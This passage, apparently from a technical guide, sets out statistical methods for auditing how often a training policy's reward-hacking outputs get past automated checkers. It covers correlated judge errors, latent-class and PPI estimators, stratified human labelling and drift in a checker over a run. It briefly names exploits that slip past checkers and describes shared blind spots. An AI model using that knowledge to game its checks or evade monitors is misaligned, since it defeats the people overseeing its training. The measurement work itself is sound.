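Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently. On MNLI, the simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy, while the real panel reached 72.0%, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%. Across the three datasets and a fourth on preferences between chatbot answers, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even though the accuracy weights came from the true labels. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene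 did slightly worse than a plain majority vote. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another.

None of these tasks was mathematics, so the figure of 2.2 should not be carried over. The judges were wrong on 28–36% of MNLI items, whereas comparing a final answer with a key is usually much easier. Some of the overlap in the judges' errors may also come from ambiguous sentences that the models all read one way and most people read another. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. All nine judges were language models, so the study doesn't measure how much a model judge's errors overlap with those of a rule-based checker.

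The data in Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's paper show a similar overlap on another task. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 chatbot responses as toxic or not, and experts had settled the true labels. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses. If their misses had been independent, their individual miss rates would imply an overlap of only 4.5%.

### Modelling correlated errors

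The obvious fix is to let the latent-class model include correlations between the checkers' errors. Medical statisticians use two main versions of such a model, which *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares in simulations.

In the multivariate probit model, each checker has a hidden continuous score for every output and flags the output if that score is above zero. Among wrong outputs, the scores follow a joint normal distribution whose means determine each checker's s and whose correlations can take any valid values. Correct outputs have their own means, which determine f, and their own correlations.

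The latent trait model is more restrictive. Each output has one hidden number, γ, which could represent how confusing its notation is, and each checker responds to it with some strength b. The correlation between the hidden scores of two checkers is then

b b′ / √((1 + b²)(1 + b′²))

Five checkers have ten pairwise correlations, but this model has to produce all ten from five values of b, and none of the correlations can be negative.

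Both dependent models need many checkers. Five checkers give 31 free pattern frequencies. The independent model has 11 unknowns, the latent trait model has 21, and the probit model has 31, so the probit model has no frequencies left for testing its fit. With four checkers, both dependent models have more unknowns than frequencies, so their estimates depend on the priors.

Cerullo and colleagues simulated five medical tests with a disease prevalence of 20%. The table shows one of their harder settings, in which the tests caught 55–70% of cases and the correlations between tests among diseased people ranged from 0.10 to 0.65. "Error" is the sum of the root-mean-square errors for sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points.

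| Model | Error, 300 people | Error, 3,000 people | Bias, 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 12.2 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Latent trait, three priors | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 | 5.2–9.0 |
| Probit, best prior | 8.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Probit, five other priors | 9.4–11.1 | 4.8–6.1 | 2.1–4.2 |

The independent model did badly, as expected. With 3,000 people, its 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 29% of the time. The latent trait model did even worse, and its error grew with the larger sample because the extra data concentrated its estimates around the wrong correlation structure. The probit model clearly did best. However, modelling dependence increased error when the tests really were independent. With 300 people, probit priors that forced every correlation to be positive gave errors of 12.1–14.0, compared with 8.8 for the independent model.

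These results are encouraging for the probit model, but they overstate how well it would work for auditing. In this setting the simulated data came from a probit model, and the priors for one test were centred near its true error rates. The larger sample also contained about 600 diseased people. At a φ of 2%, an auditor would need 30,000 accepted outputs to get 600 wrong ones.

The probit model also fails on the blind-spot run. It fits the verdicts perfectly with every correlation set to zero and φ set to 5%, so nothing in the data would raise the estimate to 10%. With enough data, correlated-error models can correct for the kind of dependence they describe, but they can't identify wrong outputs that look correct to every checker.

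### CARE's gains and Kohli's negative result

CARE, Zhao and colleagues' method, starts from the idea that judges' scores reflect both the true quality of an answer and shared distractions such as its length. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, works as follows:

1. Collect every judge's score for every item and compute the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows which judges remain related once the other judges' scores are held fixed.
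2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE takes the strongest one. If that is doubtful, a small set of human-rated items can settle it.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly they respond to that factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, uses the sparse part to sort the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then recovers how the judges score each combination of quality and distraction from a third-order moment, much like T in the three-checker formula.

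Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, up to 26.8% below a majority vote's. On the six with categories or preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five. But CARE-SVD was less accurate than the majority vote on three of those six, and an auditor without labels wouldn't know which version to trust.

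Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the others, because judges from different families also make correlated errors. But he did not run CARE, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. They also use different baselines. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare CARE with other ways of combining votes, and their main results do not include the best single judge. On Kohli's SNLI dataset, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. A method that learned to follow the best judge would have made 29% fewer errors than the majority vote, but closed less than half of the shortfall.

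CARE's setup probably also left more room for improvement. Its judges gave graded scores, which carry more information than Kohli's one-word verdicts, and they were small models of mixed quality, so good weights could help more. Most plausibly, modelling shared distractions can improve noticeably on a majority vote but doesn't make correlated judges independent.

For estimating φ, the default rule in step 3 is a serious weakness. Suppose 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, and another 7% are correct but use notation that confuses every checker. If the checkers respond equally strongly to both, the notation produces more than three times as much shared variation as the wrong answers, and CARE would mistake that variation for quality. Human-rated items could correct that choice, but they would not help with a blind spot, where no score separates wrong outputs from correct ones. In Zhao and colleagues'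 test with six worthless answer strings, CARE-Tensor cut the acceptance rate to zero for two of them but still accepted the other four 37–50% of the time.

### Reporting a range for φ

If the verdicts can't settle φ, the auditor can report every value that fits them together with what is known about the checkers. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive such bounds without any assumption about how the checkers' errors depend on each other. Suppose human labels show that a checker's sensitivity is at least s_min and its false-flag rate is at most f_max. With a flag rate of d,

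(d − f_max) / (1 − f_max) ≤ φ ≤ d / s_min

The upper bound holds because true flags alone make up at least φ × s_min of all accepted outputs. The lower bound comes from assuming that the checker catches every wrong output and raises as many false flags as the labels allow.

In the blind-spot run, A flags 9.25% of accepted outputs. If the labels support an f of at most 5% and an s of at least 45%, φ lies between 4.5% and 20.6%. The upper end is high because it is calculated as if A never flags a correct output. If the labels also show that f is at least 4%, the auditor can calculate the upper end as (d − f_min) / (s_min − f_min), which lowers it to 12.8%. The range still includes both the latent-class estimate of 5% and the true value of 10%. As before, the labels used to set the limit on s have to include unflagged outputs.

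With several checkers, the auditor computes a range for each and keeps the overlap. In the toxicity data, where 65.0% of the responses were toxic, the combined range was 46.8–74.4% after allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. GPT-4 alone determined both ends, so the two weaker models did not narrow the range. Storing only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast them, widened the range to 30.8–78.8%. An audit log should therefore record each checker's verdict separately.

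Patterns in the checkers' verdicts can also bound φ. In the blind-spot run, the three checkers unanimously flag 2.5% of outputs, so if labels show that at least 95% of these outputs are wrong, φ is at least 2.4%.

A simpler way to show the risk is to divide the latent-class estimate by 1 − b for several values of b, the share of wrong outputs that fall in a blind spot that the checkers share. An estimate of 5% becomes 6.7% if b is 25%, 10% if it is 50% and 20% if it is 75%. The calculation doesn't show which value of b is most likely, but it does show that the true rate could be well above the narrow interval around 5%.

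### Contradictions between checkers

Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. If A's error rates put φ below 3% and B's put it above 5%, and sampling error can't explain the gap, at least one of those error rates must be wrong for this run.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning for cases with no labels. The auditor sets a standard that every judge should meet, then checks every possible count of each type of true answer. If no combination of counts lets all the judges meet the standard, at least one judge falls short.

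The simplest such alarm needs only two checkers. Whenever they disagree on an output, one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. In the example, A and B disagree on 14.6% of outputs, so at least one of them errs on 7.3% or more. An auditor who had assumed that both error rates were at most 5% would know that the assumption was false.

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates his alarm with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by a panel of people. He claims that the two sets of grades can't both be more than 50% accurate on each of the three possible labels, but the published counts allow it. If the true labels were 7 wins for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have got 4, 7 and 3 of them right, and the people 4, 13 and 3. The example therefore doesn't trigger the alarm, although the reasoning behind the alarm is sound.

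Even a correct alarm can't identify which checker is faulty, and it can't detect a mistake that the checkers share. For example, the disagreement rate is 14.6% in both the ordinary run and the blind-spot run. Alarms are an easy way to reject optimistic assumptions about error rates, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence against a blind spot.

### Choosing checkers that fail differently

Using judges from different model families does not ensure that they make different mistakes. In Kohli's study, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

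For mathematics, listing the parts each checker relies on is more useful, because a shared parser causes the same kind of harm as a shared answer key.

| Checker | Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic comparison | Simplifies the difference between the answer and the key to zero | Answer extraction, parser, simplifier, key |
| Numerical substitution | Puts random values into both expressions and compares the results | Answer extraction, parser, choice of values, tolerance, key |
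| Model judge | Reads the response and compares its final answer with the key | Key, prompt, habits common to language models |
| Independent solution | Solves the problem without seeing the output or the key | The solver's ability, a final comparison of answers |
| Formal proof | Proves the answer in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step | Translation of the problem and the answer into formal language |

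Symbolic comparison and numerical substitution usually share an extractor, a parser and an answer key, so an error in any of these can affect both. Using both mainly protects against cases where symbolic comparison fails to simplify an expression. Substitution also needs well-chosen values. The expressions |x| and x agree at every positive x, so a checker that tests only positive values will treat them as equal.

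An independent solution is the most practical protection against a wrong key. The solver shouldn't be a copy of the policy or a closely related model, since models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Where a problem allows it, a program that counts the cases by brute force is better than another model.

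With a formal proof, nearly all the risk of error is in translating the problem into a formal statement, because a proof assistant will verify a proof of the wrong statement. Many problems will end with no proof that the answer is right or wrong, which should count as no verdict. A proof that the answer is wrong is very strong evidence once a person has checked the translation.

A sensible set of three checkers is numerical substitution with its own extractor, a model judge that reads the whole response, and an independent solution compared by separate code. No single extractor, parser or key then affects all three, but an ambiguous problem statement could still mislead them all. If V is a model judge, the auditor should also give one checker only the extracted answer, so that persuasive text elsewhere in the response can't influence it.

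CARE offers modest support for mixing different kinds of checker. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that judged answers on qualities such as structure and relevance, and added them one at a time to a panel of model judges. The panel's error was lowest after eight programs had been added. But they used labelled data to choose which program to add next, and the task was rating answers to questions, not checking mathematics.

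### Testing for remaining dependence

With four or more checkers, the auditor can run one test without labels. If errors are conditionally independent, the earlier covariance formula implies that

cov(A, B) × cov(C, D) = cov(A, C) × cov(B, D)

and the same holds for the third way of pairing them. If A and B share a parser that makes both of them flag the same correct answers, cov(A, B) will be too large and the equation will fail. A blind spot common to all four checkers leaves the equation intact, so passing this test is necessary but not sufficient.

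An auditor can test for particular blind spots by writing wrong answers that use exploits seen in other runs, such as a lone bracket, a page of gibberish or a wrong number that falls within a checker's tolerance, and running every checker on them. The audit can't measure any exploit that gets past every checker.

The remaining tests use human labels, ideally on one output per problem. The auditor computes the correlation between each pair of checkers separately for wrong and correct outputs, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer recommend. In the blind-spot run, the average correlation among wrong outputs would be 0.57, so the three checkers would provide only 1.4 effective votes on those outputs. With forty labelled wrong outputs, the standard error is about 0.16, so the auditor could detect a correlation of 0.57 but could easily miss one of 0.2.

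To find out where the dependence comes from, the auditor can adapt Kohli's permutation test:

1. Take the labelled wrong outputs and group them by answer form and difficulty.
2. Within each group, shuffle each checker's verdicts separately, which breaks any link between the checkers but keeps their error rates in that group.
3. Recompute the average correlation, and repeat several thousand times.
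4. Compare the real correlation with the shuffled ones, then do the same for the correct outputs.

Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.06, compared with a real value of 0.39, so difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. If the shuffled and real values are about equal, the groups account for the dependence, and fitting the latent-class model separately within each group should remove most of the bias. If the real value stays well above the shuffled ones, the checkers share something the groups don't capture. The auditor should then look at the wrong outputs that every checker accepted, replace the part the checkers share, and report a range for φ until the overlap is gone.

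## Using a small set of human labels

A few hundred human labels can narrow the range for φ considerably if the auditor chooses the right outputs to label. The checkers can help the auditor choose, even when they share a blind spot. People then measure how many outputs are wrong in each group that received the same verdicts, so the estimate needs no assumption about how the checkers' errors are related.

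### Sampling by verdict pattern

The auditor runs every reference checker on all the accepted outputs and sorts the outputs into groups, or strata, by their verdicts. People then label a random sample from each group. If W is a group's share of the accepted outputs, n the number of labels in the group and p the share of those labels that are "wrong", then

φ = sum of W × p over all groups

Var(φ) = sum of W² × p(1 − p) / n over all groups

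*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimate the stratified human mean. It is unbiased if the auditor fixes the number of labels per group before seeing any of them. The table shows an audit with 400 labels. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Reference verdicts | Share of accepted outputs | Labelled | Wrong | Contribution to φ | Standard error |
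|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Split | 8% | 150 | 30 | 1.60 | 0.26 |
| All reject | 2% | 50 | 45 | 1.80 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 76 | 3.85 | 0.53 |

The estimate of φ is 3.9%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Labelling 400 accepted outputs at random would have given a standard error of 1.0 points, and matching the stratified design's standard error would have taken about 1,300 random labels. These figures assume that outputs are independent, so the auditor should label at most one output per problem where possible, using the weights described earlier.

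The weights are essential. People marked 19% of the labelled outputs wrong, but only because the sample favours suspicious ones.

Only one labeled output from the unanimous acceptances was wrong, yet that group accounts for 73% of the remaining variance because each of its labels represents so many outputs. Labeling only the outputs that at least one checker rejected, and assuming the rest are correct, can underestimate the exploit rate. In the table, this would give 3.4%, which is fairly close. In the blind-spot run from the previous section, it would give 5.8% when the true rate is 10%, because all three checkers accepted 8,439 of the 20,000 wrong outputs.

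### When the labels find nothing

Suppose the auditor labels 300 unanimously accepted outputs and finds none wrong. If a share p of all such outputs is wrong, the chance of 300 clean labels is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1.0%, so the labels can't exclude a rate of about 1%. With n clean labels, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean labels.

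Because the group makes up 90% of accepted outputs, a 1% error rate in it would add 0.9 points to φ. Reporting the group as clean would hide that possibility.

One wrong output in 200 is nearly as uninformative. In the example, the usual interval for φ, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 2.8% to 4.9%. But an exact 95% binomial interval for 1 in 200 extends up to 2.75%, and if the other two groups are as estimated, φ could be as high as 5.9%. The auditor should use an exact interval for any group with few wrong outputs.

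### Dividing the labels between groups

The variance is lowest when each group's number of labels is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). In the example, this gives 250, 126 and 24 labels and a standard error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.53 for the rounder split and 0.69 for a split proportional to group size (360, 32 and 8). A moderate shift of labels towards the suspicious groups is therefore worthwhile, but calculating the exact optimum adds little.

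The formula needs a guess at p, and a wrong guess for the unanimous group can make the estimate of φ much worse. An auditor who trusts the checkers completely would set p to zero and give that group no labels. Suppose the auditor gives it only 50 and the checkers have a blind spot, so that 5% of the group is wrong. The standard error of φ would be 2.8 points, about twice the 1.3 points from 400 random labels. Giving at least half the labels to the unanimous group is a reasonable safeguard.

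Liu and colleagues found the same risk in real data. They hid the human labels in three datasets of preferences between model answers and in one on whether cited sources supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems, and compared ways of choosing which labels to reveal. Unequal allocation gave large gains in some cases but increased the error when the automatic scores were confident on outputs whose human labels varied.

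A pilot round can replace the guess, but if the auditor pools the pilot labels with the later ones, the estimate is too low on average. When the pilot happens to find no errors in a group, the auditor gives that group few further labels, so the underestimate is mostly left uncorrected. When the pilot finds too many errors, the group gets more labels, which bring its estimate back down. Liu and colleagues tested a cautious version that moved only part of the way towards the allocation suggested by the pilot. It had lower error than allocation by scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. On the preference datasets, it helped in one of eight configurations. They recommend starting with proportional allocation and a stratified mean, which is safe but loses some precision when wrong outputs are rare.

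### From φ to α

Converting φ to α also requires the number of wrong outputs that V rejected. The earlier conversion relied on c, the share of correct outputs that V accepts, which the auditor usually has to guess. Labelling a random sample of rejected outputs removes the guess. If a is the acceptance rate and q the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, then

α = aφ / [aφ + (1 − a)q]

Suppose V accepts half of all outputs, and 90 of 100 labelled rejections are wrong. With φ at 3.85%, 1.9% of all outputs are wrong and accepted, and 45% are wrong and rejected, so α is 1.9 / 46.9, or 4.1%. From the same labels, accuracy (π) is 53% and c is 91%.

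The 100 labels on rejected outputs are enough here, because the 3-point standard error they leave in q adds only about 0.1 points to the standard error of α. They would not be enough if the policy got most answers right. If V accepted 80% of outputs and only half of the rejected ones were wrong, the same φ would correspond to an α of 23.5%, and with 100 labels on rejections, the error in q alone would give α a standard error of 1.8 points.

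### Prediction-powered inference

When the labels are a random sample of accepted outputs, the auditor can instead use the checker's verdicts to adjust the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach, usually called PPI, for any kind of machine prediction. For a single checker R, it starts from an identity:

φ = share flagged + share wrong but not flagged − share correct but flagged

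R's verdicts on all the accepted outputs give the first term. The labelled sample gives the other two, which together correct R's bias. In the earlier running example, where φ is 2%, s is 95% and f is 7%, the estimate is 8.76% + 0.10% − 6.86% = 2%.

The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however bad R is. But it can be noisy, because the labels have to measure the 6.86% of outputs with false flags precisely enough to find a φ of 2%. A tuned version, PPI++, limits how much R's verdicts count. Let h be the share of labelled outputs that people marked wrong, d_all the flag rate among all accepted outputs and d_lab the flag rate among the labelled ones. Then

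φ = h + λ(d_all − d_lab)

Setting λ to 0 ignores R, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Suppose R happens to flag 10% of the labelled outputs but only 8.8% of all accepted outputs. The labelled sample then probably contains slightly too many wrong outputs, so the formula lowers h. With λ at 1, it lowers h by 1.2 points, which is far too much because most flags are false.

The best value of λ is

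λ = cov(wrong, flagged) / [(1 + n/N) × var(flagged)]

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number with only R's verdict. If N is very large, this equals the share of flagged outputs that are wrong minus the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong. In the example, that is 21.7% − 0.1%, or about 0.22. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. If the auditor calculates λ from the same labels, a small bias can appear, and with few labels λ itself becomes noisy.

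### Comparing the estimators

The table applies several estimators to the running example with 400 labels. It assumes independent outputs, a fixed λ and enough verdicts from R that the overall flag rate is known exactly.

| Estimator | Standard error of φ (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0.70 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.45 |
| PPI | 1.28 |
| PPI with the best λ | 0.63 |
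| Stratified by R's flag, proportional allocation | 0.63 |
| Stratified by R's flag, 200 labels in each group | 0.33 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate s and f and ignores how many labelled outputs were wrong. Ordinary PPI is also worse than using the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues explain most of this order. They prove that ordinary PPI beats the Rogan–Gladen correction, and they show that, with binary labels and verdicts, PPI with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible for randomly chosen labels. In their simulations, its intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI's. The Rogan–Gladen correction was also noticeably biased when only about 20 of 2,000 items had labels. The lowest true rate they simulated was 10%, so their results don't cover an exploit rate of 2%.

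On the Chatbot Arena data, the Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76–96 percentage points wide, compared with 35–44 for ordinary PPI and 27–30 for the tuned version. Each comparison used only 41 to 49 human labels on average, and with that many labels the standard formula gives an interval of about 23–26 points without any judge. The tuned method was therefore much safer than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but these judges were apparently too weak to improve on the human labels alone.

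Tuned PPI and proportional stratification have the same standard error in the table because both use the same information, namely how often flagged and unflagged outputs are wrong. Once the auditor has stratified by every checker's verdict, PPI adds nothing, because all the outputs in a group have identical verdicts. It can still help if a judge gives a graded score. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI separately in each group, with its own λ, and proves that for averages this does at least as well as unstratified tuned PPI in large samples. But when Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten groups by score, the best further correction of this kind reduced mean squared error by only 1.0–5.3% in their main comparisons.

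PPI requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs under audit, and stratification requires a random sample of each group. Neither method assumes anything about R's error rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only s and f to be the same in the labelled outputs as in those under audit, so it remains useful for existing labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can use R's verdicts to make n randomly chosen human labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is now the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. It also shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if R agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, R can save at most half the labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

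For an audit of accepted outputs, the "evaluated model's accuracy" is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is 98% when φ is 2%. R agrees with people on only 93% of accepted outputs, so the limit applies even though R would look like a good checker on most benchmarks. The limit applies whenever R makes mistakes on accepted outputs at least as often as V does.

The reason is easiest to see when φ is low, because ρ² is then roughly s times the share of flags that are right. R's mistakes are false flags and missed wrong outputs. If there are at least as many mistakes as wrong outputs, there are at least as many false flags as true ones. At most half the flags are then right, so ρ² can't be much above a half. In the example, ρ² is only 0.19, so 400 labels are worth about 494.

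High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a checker will reduce the number of labels needed. If people label 2% of outputs as exploits, a checker that flags 2% at random would agree with them on 96% of outputs, but its correlation with their labels would be zero.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by experts. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. On MMLU, the saving was consistently larger when they used the probability that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each answer instead of its yes-or-no verdict. It then also slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama-3-70B was being judged, but not for frontier models.

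There are two ways around the limit. One is to use a task where checking is much easier than solving, which is often true of comparing a final answer with a reliable key. If R makes only half as many mistakes on accepted outputs as V, the maximum rises from two to four. The other is to stop choosing outputs to label uniformly at random and use the checker to select them, because a checker that hardly helps to correct an estimate can still be very good at finding the outputs that people should read. In the table, splitting the 400 labels evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs cuts the standard error from 0.70 to 0.33 points, which is equivalent to using more than four times as many random labels.

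### Traps with very few labels

The 0.33 in the table is harder to achieve than it looks. Only about one unflagged output in 900 is wrong, so 200 labels from that group will contain no wrong outputs about 80% of the time. The variance formula then gives the group a standard error of zero, and the auditor has to use the zero-hit limit instead, which is 1.5% of the group, or nearly 1.4 points of φ.

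PPI can also mislead when R and the graders agree on every labelled output. Suppose s is 95%, f is 1% and φ is 2%. R then flags 2.9% of accepted outputs, and in a random sample of 30, it will agree with the graders on every output about 72% of the time. PPI's estimated correction would then be zero. With 10,000 verdicts, the auditor would report 2.9% plus or minus 0.3 points, which excludes the true rate of 2%.

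*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces evalstats, a Python package for small evaluations, warns about this case. It suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects. This leaves the estimate at 2.9% but raises the standard error to over 4 points, which reflects the uncertainty from using only 30 labels far more accurately.

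The package does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition for comparing average scores. But when φ is 2%, a random sample of 30 accepted outputs has a 55% chance of containing no wrong outputs. An auditor of rare exploits should therefore plan for a minimum number of wrong outputs in the labelled set, as well as a minimum number of labels.

In Arawjo's simulations, using PPI with a judge whose ρ² was 0.4 multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.6 on average, while at 0.2 the gain was as low as 6% in the worst setting. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge below 0.2. The checker in the running example would fail that test, but the auditor should still keep it for stratification.

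### Anchoring a latent-class model

Human labels can also improve the latent-class models described earlier. The change to the Dawid–Skene algorithm is small:

1. Give each labelled output a fixed probability of being wrong, either 1 or 0.
2. Estimate φ and every checker's s and f from all the outputs, labelled and unlabelled.
3. Update the probabilities of the unlabelled outputs only, and repeat.

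The labels rule out the swapped solution, in which "wrong" and "correct" change places. With enough labels, one checker is sufficient. In Chen and colleagues' likelihood for one checker, a labelled output contributes the joint probability of its label and verdict, and an unlabelled output contributes only the probability of its verdict. Maximizing this likelihood gives an estimate with the same large-sample variance as PPI with the best λ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds judges' error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and has a stratified version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

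The auditor should fit the model to all the accepted outputs, not just the labelled ones. If people labelled a disproportionate share of suspicious outputs, a fit to the labelled set alone would overstate φ. Error rates estimated from a small set are also unstable. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) used the Dawid–Skene model to combine five judges' ratings of news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, the model's rank correlation with human ratings was clearly higher than that of a simple average of the judges (0.555 against 0.521), but with 50 the two were nearly tied (0.529 and 0.526). Rating scales have more error rates to estimate than yes-or-no verdicts, but an audit has a similar problem when wrong outputs are rare.

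With several checkers, the model still assumes conditional independence, and a few labels can't correct the estimate when that assumption is wrong. If people label 400 random outputs from the blind-spot run, about 17 will be wrong outputs that no checker flagged, which should be nearly impossible under the model. But the other 199,600 outputs fit an independent model with a φ of 5% perfectly, so the combined estimate stays close to 5%.

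The labels are more useful for testing the model. The model predicts that 0.04% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, but 200 labels would reveal about 11 wrong outputs among them, which is enough to reject the model. The auditor should then go back to the stratified estimate.

The auditor can also use the model's probability for each output as the prediction in PPI. They average the probabilities over all the outputs, then add the average difference between label and probability in a random labelled sample. In the blind-spot run, the probabilities average 5% and the correction adds 5 points on average, which gives the true 10%. This estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the auditor fitted the model without those labels.

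### A labelling protocol

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. The following procedure makes that assumption more reasonable:

1. **Write the rules first.** Decide what counts as an equivalent answer, how to treat a missing unit or an unrequested approximation, and how many outputs to label in each group. Keep any outputs used to tune a judge's prompt out of the labelled sample. As Arawjo points out, even informal tuning makes the judge look better on those outputs than on the rest.
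2. **Hide the verdicts.** Graders shouldn't see what V or any reference checker decided, which group an output came from or which checkpoint produced it. Mix accepted and rejected outputs in random order, so that graders can't assume that an output earned a reward.
3. **Check the problem before the output.** To guard against a wrong key, have someone solve the problem or verify the key without seeing the policy's answer.
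4. **Use two graders.** Each independently chooses "correct", "wrong" or "cannot tell" and records a short reason.
5. **Adjudicate disagreements.** A third person decides without knowing which grader gave which label. Keep the original labels, because they show how often graders disagree.

If there isn't enough money for two graders on every output, the second grader should start with the outputs that every checker accepted. In the 400-label example, one mistaken label in that group changes φ by 0.45 points, compared with 0.04 points among outputs that every checker rejected.

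"Cannot tell" is the right label for an ambiguous problem or a truncated answer, but the auditor should keep these cases in the data. If graders can't decide on 4 of the 200 unanimous acceptances, counting all four as correct leaves φ at 3.9%, and counting them as wrong raises it to about 5.7%. The auditor should report both figures, and resolving those four cases would be a very good use of an expert's time.

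Graders also make mistakes that adjudication misses, for instance when both misread a problem in the same way. If the auditor knows roughly how often the final labels are wrong, they can correct each group's estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the formula, s_g, the share of wrong outputs that graders mark wrong, replaces s, and f_g, the share of correct outputs that they mark wrong, replaces f.

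With an s_g of 95% and an f_g of 0.5%, the estimated error rates for the three groups in the example change from 0.5%, 20% and 90% to 0%, 20.6% and 94.7%. The estimate of φ falls from 3.9% to 3.5%. Grader error alone would, on average, cause one of the 200 unanimous acceptances to be marked wrong, so the one marked wrong in the example is no longer evidence that the checkers missed anything.

To estimate s_g and f_g, the auditor can hide outputs whose correct label is certain among those being graded, such as answers settled by a formal proof or exhaustive computation. These should resemble the real outputs in form and difficulty, since graders will rarely misjudge an obvious error. The estimate of f_g must be very precise for the unanimous group. Even if graders made no mistakes on 600 hidden correct outputs, f_g could still be as high as 0.5%, which is enough to explain the one output marked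 wrong.

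## Telling exploit growth from checker drift during a training run

The estimates so far describe a single checkpoint. During a run, an auditor mainly wants to know whether exploitation is growing. The flag rate is the easiest signal to track, because R can score every checkpoint without human help, but it can rise when the policy has learned no new exploit and stay flat while the policy learns one.

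### Four causes of a changed flag rate

In the running example, φ is 2%, s is 95% and f is 7%, so R flags 8.8% of accepted outputs. Suppose R flags 11% at a later checkpoint. Several explanations fit:

| Explanation | φ | s | f | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 2% | 95% | 7% | 8.8% |
| More exploits | 4.5% | 95% | 7% | 11% |
| More false flags, no new exploits | 2% | 95% | 9.3% | 11% |
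| Many more exploits, most of which R misses | 10% | 47% | 7% | 11% |

False flags become more common if the policy starts writing correct answers in forms that R can't parse. Sensitivity falls if the policy learns to write wrong answers that both R and V accept. A change in the mix of problems can also shift the flag rate. If R falsely flags 1% of correct numerical answers and 15% of correct symbolic ones, f rises from 7% to 9.3% when the numerical share drops from 57% to 41%, even though R's error rate on each kind is unchanged.

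For a fixed mix of problems, the change in the flag rate splits exactly into three parts, where a bar means the average of the two checkpoints:

change in d = (s̄ − f̄) × change in φ + φ̄ × change in s + (1 − φ̄) × change in f

Say the exploit rate φ rises from 2% to 4%, the checker's sensitivity s falls from 95% to 80%, and its false-flag rate f rises from 7% to 8%. The flag rate rises by 2.1 percentage points. More exploits add 1.6 points, more false flags add 1.0, and the lower sensitivity subtracts 0.45. In this example, the one-point rise in f changes the flag rate about twice as much as the 15-point drop in s.

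If there are several groups of problems, the auditor applies this formula within each group and weights each result by that group's average share of accepted outputs. The effect of the change in mix is the sum, over groups, of each group's average flag rate times the change in its share.

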